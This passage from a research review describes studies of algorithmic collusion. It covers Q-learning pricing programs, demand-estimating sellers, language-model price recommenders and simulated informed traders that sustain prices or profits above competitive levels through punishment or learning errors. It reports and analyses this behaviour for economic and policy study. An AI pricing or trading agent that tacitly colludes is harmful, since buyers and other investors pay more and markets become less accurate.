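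For Q-learners, it is more useful to add a benchmark for the rival's response. A seller that simply maximises current profit also lowers its price when a competitor does, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the competitor's cut, so a falling price doesn't by itself show punishment. The Q-learning sellers lowered theirs by 1.30 per unit, about three times as much as the most responsive profit-maximising sellers, and the deviation lost money. Tran and Yu classed the Q-learning sellers as punishing.

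Tran and Yu agree with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso on what happens after a brief undercut, but the two teams reach different conclusions because they tested different deviations and set different standards for enforcement. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is stronger than ordinary competition and makes the tested cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no deviation be profitable.

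Tran and Yu acknowledge that they force deviations of only one period, so their test could miss a seller that punishes only large or lasting cuts. Conversely, the best-response calculation shows that a seller can pass the test even though a longer plan would defeat that seller.

The stricter standard fits the economic theory of collusion better. A firm that considers cheating can choose any plan, so a threat that deters only the least effective one doesn't make high prices an equilibrium. But the weaker standard may be enough to predict what two Q-learners with frozen policies will charge, since neither will ever try the profitable plan.

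The threat of punishment is less reliable if one firm keeps learning while its rival's pricing rule stays fixed. With enough exploration, the learning firm could eventually discover how to undercut profitably. If both firms keep learning, the rival's rule also changes, and a plan that worked against the old rule may no longer be profitable.

### New partners

A program that has learned a general rule for punishing undercutters should be able to use it against a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues gave their programs new partners, the profit index fell to about 0.20, then partly recovered with further learning. They concluded that the coordination was almost completely specific to each pair of programs.

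The experimenter has to turn learning off to separate what a program brings to a new market from what it learns there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues did this in 2022 with programs that could choose among 20 prices. Programs from separate training runs returned to the Nash price on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner's behavior.

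Letting each program see only its own last price made high prices survive a change of partner. Such a program cannot respond to its rival, so punishment cannot explain why its price stays high after rematching.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test in the original market with 2,000 random matchings. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4% of matchings. If both sellers charged the average price across the rematched pairs, their profit index would be about 0.22, close to what Calvano and colleagues had measured just after rematching. The two teams trained their programs differently but got similar results, so the collapse seems reliable.

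The collapse's implications for punishment are less clear. Two programs that are used to different prices may each treat the other's usual price as a deviation, even if both had a working scheme with their old partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked for this by matching programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The price index still fell to 0.138. Two such programs could stay at their common price if they started there, but the index averages over all 225 starting situations, and from most of these the programs evidently did not return to that price. So the programs had not learned a general method of returning to a high price, though they may still have punished their original partners.

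In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each program with a rival that starts at a high price and follows the trigger rule from the first section. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77%) undercut the rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation.

This result is stronger evidence against the idea that Q-learners understand threats in general. But the programs had never met this rival, and because their learning was turned off, they could not adjust after it carried out its threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishment rules by hand in a table of the same size, and both punished undercutting as designed. The table can therefore hold a proper punishment rule, but training had not produced one.

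### Trained programs that keep adapting

A real firm would choose which trained program to use and how quickly the program should adapt to its rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) treat this choice as a game and ask whether profit-seeking firms would choose programs that collude.

Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the 1,000 programs by their profits with their training partner and against an opponent that plays the exact best response. Some programs colluded little, others colluded with their partner but were easy to exploit, and a robust group did well on both measures. Each firm could choose an untrained program or any of these three types at one of three learning rates, which made ten options. Programs from different training pairs then competed for 10,000 periods, about three months if sellers change prices every 15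 minutes.

When both firms had a unit cost of 1, prices stayed high. In one equilibrium, both firms chose a colluding but exploitable program with a high learning rate, and the profit index was about 0.70. In another, they mixed such programs with robust ones, and the index was about 0.50. In both equilibria, neither firm could have earned more by switching to another of the ten options. Programs that have stopped learning mostly fail to collude with programs they did not train with, but programs that keep learning can restore much of the collusion within months. Pairs that had trained together reached an even higher index, above 0.80, with almost no adaptation.

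The robust programs also qualify the result of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, because the average gain from the best plan does not show the large differences between programs. Some Q-learners kept prices high even with an opponent that would have exploited any weakness. Programs trained with UCB, a method that favours options that look promising or have rarely been tried, also colluded with their training partners, but best-response opponents could often exploit them.

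Luo and colleagues found no evidence that any of the trained pairs had credible threats, which are punishments that it would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out. Similarly, Calvano and colleagues found that their programs very rarely played a best reply in every one of the 225 situations.

Collusion also depended on the firms' costs. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the lower-cost firm mostly chose a program that colluded little and adapted slowly, and high prices did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit index of 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their programs had identical settings and had trained together. A cost of 0.8 for both firms also made possible an equilibrium in which both chose programs that colluded little.

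Luo and colleagues also varied the programs' starting values, rescaling the trained tables so that a program began with either high or more modest estimates of future profit. Prices were lower when firms could choose the modest estimates. A firm would prefer these if it thought its rival was likely to exploit it, so the outcome depends partly on what each firm believes about the other's software.

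The equilibria hold only for firms that choose among these ten options and know each other's costs. The programs also trained with the same costs and demand they faced in the test, an advantage real firms may lack.

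## Theories of how prices rise without threats

Many of the trained Q-learners kept prices high even though their reaction to a price cut would not have deterred a patient rival from undercutting them. Theorists have found several ways learning can raise prices without any deterrent. In most of their models, the programs have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish a price cut, which means the high prices must come from how the programs learn.

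### Value estimates that rise and fall together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study Q-learners that keep only one estimate for each price. The learners explore independently, but their estimates can still become linked, an effect Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling.

The payoffs from the first section show how this works. A seller earns 5 if both price high, 3 if both price low, 8 if it undercuts its rival and 1 if its rival undercuts it. In this example, only current profit counts and the learning rate is 0.1. Programs A and B have been pricing high for a while, so each estimates that the high price earns 5. Each estimates that the low price earns 3, based on an earlier time when both priced low.

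Suppose A tries the low price by chance and earns 8. Its estimate rises only to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5, which is still below 5, so A returns to the high price. Further trials raise the estimate to 3.95, 4.36, 4.72 and finally 5.05, so A needs five profitable undercuts in a row before it prefers the low price. If it picks one of the two prices at random in 10% of periods, five undercuts take about 100 periods.

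Once A switches, B earns only 1 at the high price and soon starts pricing low as well. Both then earn 3, and their estimates of what the low price earns fall together. The table continues the example from the period when A switches, assuming that B has made four trials by then and that neither program explores again. Both programs price low in the periods omitted from the table.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's estimates afterwards (high, low) | B's estimates afterwards (high, low) |
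|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5.00, 5.05 | 5.00, 4.72 |
| 1 | low | high | 5.00, 5.34 | 4.60, 4.72 |
| 2 | low | low | 5.00, 5.11 | 4.60, 4.55 |
| 3 | low | high | 5.00, 5.40 | 4.24, 4.55 |
| 5 | low | low | 5.00, 4.94 | 4.24, 4.25 |
| 6 | high | low | 4.60, 4.94 | 4.24, 4.63 |
| 9 | high | low | 4.24, 4.57 | 4.24, 4.69 |
| 12 | low | low | 4.24, 4.15 | 4.24, 4.23 |
| 13 | high | high | 4.32, 4.15 | 4.32, 4.23 |

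By period 13, each program again has a higher estimate for the high price than for the low one. Both return to the high price in the same period, so each earns 5 and its estimate for that price climbs back towards 5. An observer would see a price war followed by a recovery, although neither program can store its rival's past prices.

The recovery depends on the two programs being nearly synchronized. If B had made only two trials, its estimate for the low price would have been 3.95, and by the same arithmetic both programs would have remained stuck at the low price.

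Banchio and Mantegazza analyse a similar game in which two players each either keep $2 or put it into a pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays more, whatever the other player does. In simulations with 10% exploration, Q-learners nevertheless cooperated most of the time when g was large, in irregular cycles like the one above. For programs that start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza derive the exploration rate below which cooperation can persist:

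$$\varepsilon^*=1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

At g = 1.1, choosing at random in about 10% of periods is enough to rule out lasting cooperation. At g = 1.8, where keeping the money gains little, the choice must be random in about 67% of periods, far more than anyone uses in practice. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates, and some still lead to the Nash outcome.

The formula assumes that each update is vanishingly small. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports simulations with almost no exploration and a learning rate of 0.005, in which cooperation appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more. By the formula, it could appear at almost any g above 1. So coupling does occur in simulations, but the formula does not predict well how often it occurs.

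### Updating prices that nobody charged

Coupling arises because a program learns at different speeds about different prices. While it charges the high price, it updates its estimate for that price in almost every period and its estimate for the low price only when it explores. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if one price is best whatever the rivals do, a memoryless program that updates all its estimates at the same speed will learn that price. The proof holds for any number of rivals, even if they use different algorithms.

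Counterfactual updating is one way to get equal speeds. After each period, the program also calculates what the prices it did not charge would have earned against its rival's actual price. In the example, the estimate for the low price would move towards 8 whenever both sellers priced high, and it would pass 5 after five periods without any experiments. Once both priced low, the estimate for the high price would fall towards 1, and the programs would not return to the high price.

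Banchio and Mantegazza describe earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that had already found this. Two sellers with a unit cost of 2 offered the same product and chose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. Programs that updated only their estimate for the price they had charged settled well above the competitive level, while programs with counterfactual updating ended at competitive prices. This market has two Nash prices, about 2.03 and 2.13, because the price list is coarse. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that programs with equal updating speeds and a little exploration must end at one of them.

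Calvano and colleagues attributed the same high prices to inflated starting values, which make a program stop exploring too early. The two explanations are compatible because in both, the program lacks current information about prices it no longer charges. It can get that information by experiment or by calculation.

To calculate what a different price would have earned, the program must know its rival's price and how customers would have responded. Their response is easy to work out when everyone buys from the cheapest seller, but harder when products differ. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that a market's designer, such as the operator of an ad auction, could supply the missing information.

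Counterfactual updating does not prevent all collusion, however. The calculation holds the rival's price fixed, so it shows what an undercut would have earned in that period but not how the rival would have responded later. The proof also covers only programs without memory, so it does not rule out punishment by programs that remember past prices.

### Experiments that coincide or stop too soon

The programs in the coupling model explore at random and at different times. In *Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021), the sellers instead experiment at the same time. Both use UCB, which tries promising or neglected prices without randomness. If demand is not random either, two identical programs soon have identical records and charge the same price in every period. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) report in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive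 Prices* that this happens from the third round on.

Two such programs would receive only two of the four payoffs in the example, 5 when both price high and 3 when both price low. They would never receive the 8 for undercutting, so the high price would seem better. The sellers exchange no messages and may have installed their software separately, but their programs run the same experiments because the code is identical.

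*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) extends the result from UCB to all deterministic programs of this simple kind, provided that both sellers use the same one. The result holds even if the programs have no information that a rival exists. High prices can also persist if two UCB programs use a little randomness, choosing at random only when two prices look equally good. Sellers should be less likely to reach high prices this way if they use different software or if their sales vary a lot for unrelated reasons, because their records would differ.

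Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied programs that explore too little. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), they found that memoryless programs could settle on high prices when their exploration was limited, but did not when they could explore fully. In the coupling example, if A stopped exploring after its fourth undercut, its estimate for the low price would stay at 4.72. A would price high from then on, although undercutting B would earn 8 every time, and only this uncorrected estimate would keep the price up.

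Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that such programs are suboptimal by design, so a firm could earn more with better software. But experiments on real customers cost money, so a firm may have good reason to stop them early.

### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Many firms use pricing software that is simpler than Q-learning. The software fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, then sets the price that would earn the most on that curve. Baek and colleagues show that this can raise prices too, because the curve omits rivals' prices.

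Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The Nash price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. If the rival's price varies around 4 independently of the seller's own, the seller's data scatter around the line 16 − 2p, and the best price on that line is 4. But if the two prices have always moved together, r equals p and the data lie on the line 12 − p. The seller then estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by one unit instead of two, so it charges 6.

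When a seller and its rival both raise their prices, the seller loses fewer customers than it would have if the rival's price had stayed the same. If the seller doesn't account for the rival's price, it underestimates how much customers care about price. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

Earlier studies got high prices from such programs only by linking the sellers explicitly, for example by correlating their experiments. In Baek and colleagues' model, the sellers begin with independent random prices and never see each other's, yet their prices become correlated. Suppose both experiment around a price of 2. Each fits a demand line close to 14 − 2p and raises its price towards 3.5. Because both prices rise together, the new data make demand look less sensitive to price, and both sellers raise their prices further.

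Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation persists and prices end above the Nash level if the sellers' average experimental prices were similar enough and on the same side of the Nash price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of averages meet this condition. When both sellers experiment around the same average with very little variation, prices stay near that average if it was between the Nash and monopoly prices. Otherwise, prices end at the monopoly level, even if the average was far below the Nash price.

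The proofs assume linear demand and identical firms. Baek and colleagues also simulated rental housing in Greater Boston, with varied products and customers and demand estimates from earlier research. They treated the observed rents as the Nash benchmark. Simulated rents ended above this benchmark in a wide range of experiments, and got there quickly.

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) examine sellers that also ignore rivals but keep adding small random changes to their prices. If these changes fade too fast, the market can settle at many different prices. Three simulated runs with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between. If the changes do not fade, sellers eventually learn from the independent variation how customers really respond, and prices converge to the Nash level. However, the sellers permanently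 lose some revenue because they never stop charging slightly wrong prices.

A seller that includes its rival's price in its demand estimate avoids this loss. In the example, it would recover the true formula, 12 − 2p + r. Wu and Zeevi find that these informed sellers earn strictly more than sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, and that a market with at least one informed seller converges to the competitive outcome. They conclude that firms have no lasting reason to ignore each other's prices.

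This conclusion depends on what informed sellers are compared with. Wu and Zeevi compare them with sellers that ignore rivals and experiment permanently, but two sellers whose experiments have faded may be earning more than the Nash profit. Wu and Zeevi argue that this would not last, because a seller gains by experimenting more than its rival, which gives the rival a reason to experiment more too. That is plausible for a firm that looks for better prices, but a firm with unusually high profits may not be looking for them.

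### Two sellers that use the same model

Prices are correlated more directly if both sellers get their recommendations from the same AI model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse two sellers that rely on one pre-trained language model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its developer periodically retrains it on how well its recommendations did. A second parameter, output fidelity, measures how closely the recommendations follow that tendency.

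In the 5, 3, 8, 1 market, a high recommendation earns less than a low one if the rival's recommendation is unrelated, because pricing low earns more whatever the rival charges. If both sellers get the same recommendation, a high one earns 5 and a low one 3. If the two recommendations are identical in more than 60% of cases and independent in the rest, high recommendations earn more on average, and retraining on profits would favour them even if neither seller knows what the other uses.

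In Cao and Hu's model, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome if output fidelity is below a critical level. Above that level, high prices can also be stable, depending on where the model starts. Settings that make a language model's answers more consistent raise its fidelity, so an ordinary engineering choice could push a market past the critical level.

In this theoretical model, the effect would disappear if the recommendations were less consistent or came from separate language models with unrelated tendencies. But language models from different developers may have similar tendencies. Experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found that pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not meaningfully deter collusion.

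### A learner with no regret and a rival that exploits its habits

In the theories described so far, high prices involve a mistake by a program, which has a wrong estimate, has not tried enough prices, or attributes its rival's influence to itself. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that prices can be high even when neither seller makes a mistake or threatens the other.

One of their sellers uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra profit that the seller would have earned with the best single fixed price, given the prices its rival actually charged:

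$$R_T=\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p,r_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,r_t)$$

Here π(p, r) is the seller's profit at price p when its rival charges r. Suppose a seller in the 5, 3, 8, 1 market prices high for 100 periods, and its rival prices high in 60 of them. The seller earns 60 × 5 + 40 × 1 = 340. It would have earned 60 × 8 + 40 × 3 = 600 by always pricing low, so its regret is 260, or 2.6 per period. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per period falls to zero over time, whatever the rival does.

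With only these two prices, a no-regret seller would almost always have to choose the low one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use a longer list of prices between 0 and 1. The sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and a single buyer, willing to pay up to 1, buys from the cheaper seller. The Nash price is close to zero.

Now suppose the rival picks a price at random from the whole range in every period and ignores what the learner does. At price p, the learner gets the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. These earnings are highest at a price of 0.5, so a no-regret learner ends up charging about 0.5 and earning 0.25 per period. The rival makes the sale when its price is lower and earns about 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price. The learner would earn less if it cut its price to almost zero, because the rival often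 charges much more.

The rival can do better by choosing carefully how often it charges each price. In about 37% of periods, it charges close to 1. In the rest, it varies its price between 0.37 and 1 so that the learner earns about 0.37 on average at any price in this range. By charging prices near the top slightly more often, it makes the learner settle on the highest of these prices. The learner then makes the sale in about 37% of periods at a price near 1, and the rival makes it in the others at an average price of about 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 per period, so the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated this average numerically for lists of up to 200 prices. They proved only that the average is at least about 0.01 when the rival prices uniformly at random.

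The result holds even when the rival's strategy is simple. If the learner uses a no-regret algorithm and the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays well above the competitive level and both sellers share the gain.

The rival's strategy contains no threat, since it never responds to anything. The learner responds only by moving towards the price that would have earned it the most so far. If the rival undercut more often, the learner would lower its price and the rival would eventually earn less. The rival therefore has a reason to keep some of its prices high, even though the learner is only competing in the ordinary way.

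A stricter standard for the learner is no swap regret, which means that it could not have earned much more by replacing any one of its prices with another wherever it had used that price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learner meets this standard, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its algorithm. The price is high, but by the test of enforcement used for trained Q-learners, nobody punishes undercutting. The result is therefore neither genuine nor spurious collusion, as Calvano and colleagues use the terms.

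The high price disappears if both sellers learn this way. Earlier work cited by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices become competitive when both sellers have no swap regret, so some researchers have proposed swap regret as a legal test. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose a price that has clearly done worse on average than another. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) also concludes that learners of this kind reach competitive prices, and reports that several standard algorithms did so in experiments.

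These proofs don't guarantee that prices will fall soon. For mean-based algorithms, the bound on how long this takes grows with k³ᵏ for a list of k prices, which is about 10⁷⁸ for 20 prices. Prices may fall much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Having no regret also isn't enough to bring prices down, because some no-regret algorithms can keep prices high even when both sellers use them.

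### Proofs that learners can reach enforced collusion

Programs with memory can learn something closer to collusion in Harrington's sense. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* for Q-learners that remember the previous period and choose between two prices. The learners train by self-play, using a single table to set both sellers' prices.

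They learn a rule called Pavlov, under which both sellers price low for one period whenever their last prices differed and price high otherwise. Let D again be the profit from undercutting, C the profit when both price high and N the Nash profit. The undercutter gains D − C at once and loses C − N in the next period, so the rule deters undercutting only if

$$\delta>\frac{D-C}{C-N}$$

With profits of 8, 5 and 3, the right-hand side is 1.5, so Pavlov cannot deter undercutting in that market. If undercutting earned 6 instead of 8, a discount factor above 0.5 would be enough.

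At the start, the table gives the low price the higher estimate in every situation, but its estimates for the high price are optimistic. As both sellers keep pricing low, their estimate for the low price falls below the one for the high price, and both try the high price in the same period. They then alternate between the two prices until the estimate for pricing low after a period of high prices also falls below the estimate for pricing high. From then on, both keep their prices high.

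In the proof without exploration, the two sellers always charge the same price, so neither undercuts the other. The rule's response to undercutting is left over from the starting table, which favoured the low price everywhere. Bertrand and colleagues therefore also prove a version with a little exploration, in which undercuts occur and the programs still learn Pavlov.

The proof assumes that both sellers share a table, which ensures that they switch to the high price together. Rival firms do not normally share one. The proof also needs suitable starting values and a low learning rate. It shows that simple learning can lead to an enforced high price, but not that separate programs in a real market are likely to reach one.

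Two other results cover a wider range of learners and outcomes. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that programs with limited memory can learn a large set of equilibria, including ones that depend on punishment, with probability as close to 1 as desired. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for players that learn while they play and respond imperfectly, provided they are patient and remember enough. The proof applies to potential games, in which a single function tracks how each player's payoff changes when only that player changes its action.

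Both are versions of the folk theorem, which holds that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Competitive pricing is also one of these outcomes, so the proofs do not predict how often learning will lead to enforced collusion.

### What better learning would change

More capable programs should make fewer of the mistakes described above. More exploration or counterfactual updating breaks the coupling of estimates, and a demand model that includes rivals' prices removes the omitted-variable bias. But a program that observes and remembers its rival's prices and plans ahead also has the abilities needed for tacit collusion, so better learning could replace accidental high prices with enforced ones.

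The evidence for such a shift is mixed. The neural-network methods DQN and PPO mostly priced closer to the Nash level than Q-learning did. But *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports experiments in which language-model sellers quickly reached high prices.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested soft actor-critic, a more advanced neural-network method, in the usual two-seller market. The program can charge any price within a range, applies what it learns to nearby prices and explores most where its estimates are least certain. Some pairs reached high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning, but 50,000 periods is still almost six years at one price change per hour.

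In 36% of Frick's simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period undercut unprofitable. Where no punishment supported high prices, keeping them was typically a small mistake, since a seller could gain at most a few hundredths of a percent by deviating. A better learner would gain little by correcting it, so these prices could last without enforcement.

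## Simulations of trading and auctions

Pricing programs can usually see each other's prices, but traders on a financial exchange rarely see who placed which order. They see the price that results from everyone's orders, so they can't easily tell when a rival becomes more aggressive. Simulated traders have still earned more than the competitive profit, sometimes by punishing aggressive trading and sometimes because of a flaw in how they learn.

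### The Kyle market

Much of this work builds on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, traders buy and sell an asset whose value becomes public at the end. Informed traders know the value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker takes the other side of all orders, but sees only their total and moves the price in proportion to it. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (2020) describes the noise as camouflage, because it prevents the market maker from telling how much of the total comes from informed traders.

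Let v be the true value minus the expected value, and p the price minus the expected value. If orders add up to y, then p = λy, and a trader that orders x units earns (v − p)x. When v is positive, the trader wants to buy, but each extra unit raises the price of all the units it buys. A trader's intensity is x/v.

Colluding sellers charge more, whereas colluding traders order less. Tran and Yu give the benchmarks for a market in which the noise orders and the value have the same standard deviation. A lone informed trader does best with an intensity of 1. Two competing traders each trade at 0.71, and a cartel of two at 0.53 each, which earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. The table shows what their formulas imply when v is 1 and the noise orders happen to cancel out:

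| | Orders of the two traders | Price increase | Profits of the two traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| Cartel | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 and 0.27 |
| One trader leaves the cartel | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.30 and 0.20 |

The price moves two thirds of the way to the true value when traders compete but only half of the way when they form a cartel, so other investors learn less from the price under a cartel.

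As in the pricing market, each trader gains by deviating and its rival loses. If the traders could see each other's orders, a trigger rule would sustain the cartel at any discount factor above 0.53. But the deviation in the table adds only 0.27 to the total order flow, while the noise orders have a standard deviation of 1, so a trader that punished every suspiciously large total would mostly be reacting to noise.

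The table also overstates the cartel's gain, because it keeps λ at its competitive value of 0.47. A market maker that adapted to the cartel's cautious trading would raise λ to 0.5, and by the same formulas the cartel would then earn about 6% more than competitors do, instead of 12.5%.

### Punishment in a market with little noise

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learning programs. The main experiments use two programs, each of which chooses among 15 orders based on the current value, the last value and the last price. This takes a table of 46,500 cells. The market maker also learns, by estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods.

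The model also includes investors who ignore news about the current value, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. If there are many of these investors, the market maker can pass most orders on to them, and the informed traders can place orders that are large compared with the noise. If there are few, the market maker mainly tries to infer the value from the orders, as in Kyle's original model, and the informed traders must keep their orders small enough for the noise to hide them.

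With many inattentive investors and a standard deviation of 0.1 in noise orders, the profit index averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 sessions, and the traders earned about 10% more than they would have in competition. By the model's formulas, an informed trader's order averages roughly 100 units in this market, so noise of 0.1 is negligible. A trader that knows the last value and price can work out the informed traders' total order almost exactly.

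The programs used this information in a way that resembles a price-trigger strategy, which Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed in 1984. Each trader trades little as long as the price moves moderately with the value. After an unusually large price move, they all trade aggressively for a while.

Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error can lead to collusion. At first the programs trade at random, and aggressive orders earn the most against a random rival. Once both programs trade aggressively, these orders earn less, and their estimated value falls in every situation. Occasional experiments then show that cautious orders do better after a moderate price move. When both programs trade cautiously, the next price move is also moderate, so the same situation recurs and the estimated value of caution rises. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest estimated value,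 so the programs trade aggressively, which acts as the punishment.

To test the reaction, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order after training. An order of about 0.25% of a trader's usual size caused no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each caused a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. The reaction hardly depended on the size of the disturbance, as one would expect from a trigger. This fits less well with prices that merely drift back. When the experimenters instead forced one trader to order more, both traded aggressively in the next period and lost money.

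They then removed the last price from the programs' memory, and the profit index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the high profits depended on the reaction to prices, but weaker evidence that the reaction would deter every deviation. Dou and colleagues report that no small change to a program's rule was profitable. However, a trader could also follow a longer plan, and such plans defeated many of the trained sellers in the pricing market.

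### Aggressive orders that programs abandon too early

The traders also earned high profits when the noise had a standard deviation of 100, about as large as their own orders. But they no longer reacted to an unexpected noise order. When one trader ordered more, it earned more in that period at its rival's expense, and the rival did not change how it traded.

Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a learning error they call over-pruning. Suppose an aggressive order earns 5 on average and a cautious one 4, the program has estimated both correctly, and its learning rate is 0.1. If noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same time as the program, the price jumps and the aggressive order might lose 25. The program's estimate for that order then falls to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 25 = 2, so it switches to the cautious order and tries the aggressive one again only when it experiments at random.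 If noise traders happen to sell instead, the aggressive order might earn 35, which raises the estimate to 8. The program then keeps using that order, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back towards 5.

Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. The effect is greater for aggressive orders because noise affects large orders more than small ones. Each program ends up trading as if it were risk-averse, although it was designed only to maximise profit. Each earns more because the other makes the same mistake.

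Each program tries every order more than a million times through random exploration alone. But because the learning rate stays at 0.01, each estimate depends mostly on the last few hundred results, so a run of bad luck late in training can probably determine which orders the programs keep using.

The two mechanisms leave the traders with the same profit, although different people pay for it:

| | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 100 |
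|---|---|---|
| Rival's reaction to a forced aggressive order | Trades aggressively in the next period | None |
| Average profit of each informed trader | 54 | 54 |
| Total loss of inattentive investors | 108 | 88 |
| Total loss of noise traders | About 0 | 20 |

In the simulations of Dou and colleagues, punishment was the main mechanism sustaining collusion at noise levels up to about 3, and over-pruning was the main one from about 20. Profits were lowest between those levels. More noise weakens punishment because prices reveal less about the rival, but it strengthens over-pruning because bad luck becomes more severe. The discount factor matters for punishment but has little effect on over-pruning, which involves no fear of later losses.

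With few inattentive investors, only over-pruning occurred at every noise level. A proof by Tran and Yu helps explain this. In Kyle's original market, doubling the noise leads informed traders to double their orders and leaves prices unchanged, so less noise does not make a rival's orders easier to detect.

### Whether over-pruning is collusion

Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short run by deviating in a way that harms the others. The definition does not require punishment. They acknowledge that over-pruning may not count as collusion in the sense of Calvano and colleagues, but argue that it matters just as much because its effects on the market are largely the same.

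In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the finance writer Aaron Brown objects to calling either outcome collusion. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself denies that there was one. Economists have long spoken of tacit collusion where no agreement exists, so his objection does not count against using the word for the low-noise result. The objection is stronger for over-pruning, where no trader responds to what another does.

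Tran and Yu trained Q-learning traders in 600 simulated markets at their standard noise level and then applied their paired-copy test. On a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a cartel), trading intensity was 0.86 and the profit index was 0.46. A single deviation gained 23% of a period's competitive profit, and the rival's response to a forced deviation was zero to within 0.003. The traders were therefore not enforcing the cartel that outcomes alone would have suggested.

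Further checks suggest that a learning error caused the low trading. Programs that valued only current profit traded even less than a cartel would, although future punishment could not deter them. When programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed, a method called counterfactual updating, trading rose to slightly above the competitive level.

A single Q-learner with no rival and no concern for the future also traded too little. Its intensity fell short of the best intensity, 1, by about 0.91√α, where α is the learning rate. The shortfall is about 0.35 at the rate of 0.15 that Tran and Yu used for their traders, but the formula gives only 0.09 at a rate of 0.01. Since a lone trader cannot collude, over-pruning is better described as a common mistake that happens to benefit rivals.

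The low-noise result is less settled. When Tran and Yu recreated that market, the rival responded to a deviation, significantly in three of five training runs, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. The deviator still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit, and the profit index was 0.28 instead of 0.75. The two teams used different learning rates and lists of orders, and Tran and Yu tested the single most profitable deviation, not a small change to the rule. Their result casts doubt on the strength of the punishment, but it does not show that Dou and colleagues' programs would fail the same test.

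### What cautious trading costs other investors

Dou and colleagues found that more collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, whichever mechanism produced the collusion. They measure accuracy by the gap between the value and the average price for that value. In the benchmark table, this gap is a third of v in competition and half of v in a cartel, so a full cartel makes the error 50% larger. Prices also become less informative, because the informed traders' orders vary less compared with the noise. Liquidity falls, meaning that a random order adds more to the market maker's holdings.

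In the low-noise market, inattentive investors lost 108 per period, but they would have lost most of that even if the traders had competed, because the traders were better informed. If collusion raises the traders' profits by 10%, it accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

Who loses also depends on the market. When Dou and colleagues raised the noise to 250, the inattentive investors gained 16 per period and noise traders lost about 125. When there were few inattentive investors, noise traders bore almost the whole loss. The market maker broke even throughout. Adding informed traders eventually lowers the profit index, which fell in the low-noise market as their number rose from four to nine.

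### First-price and second-price auctions

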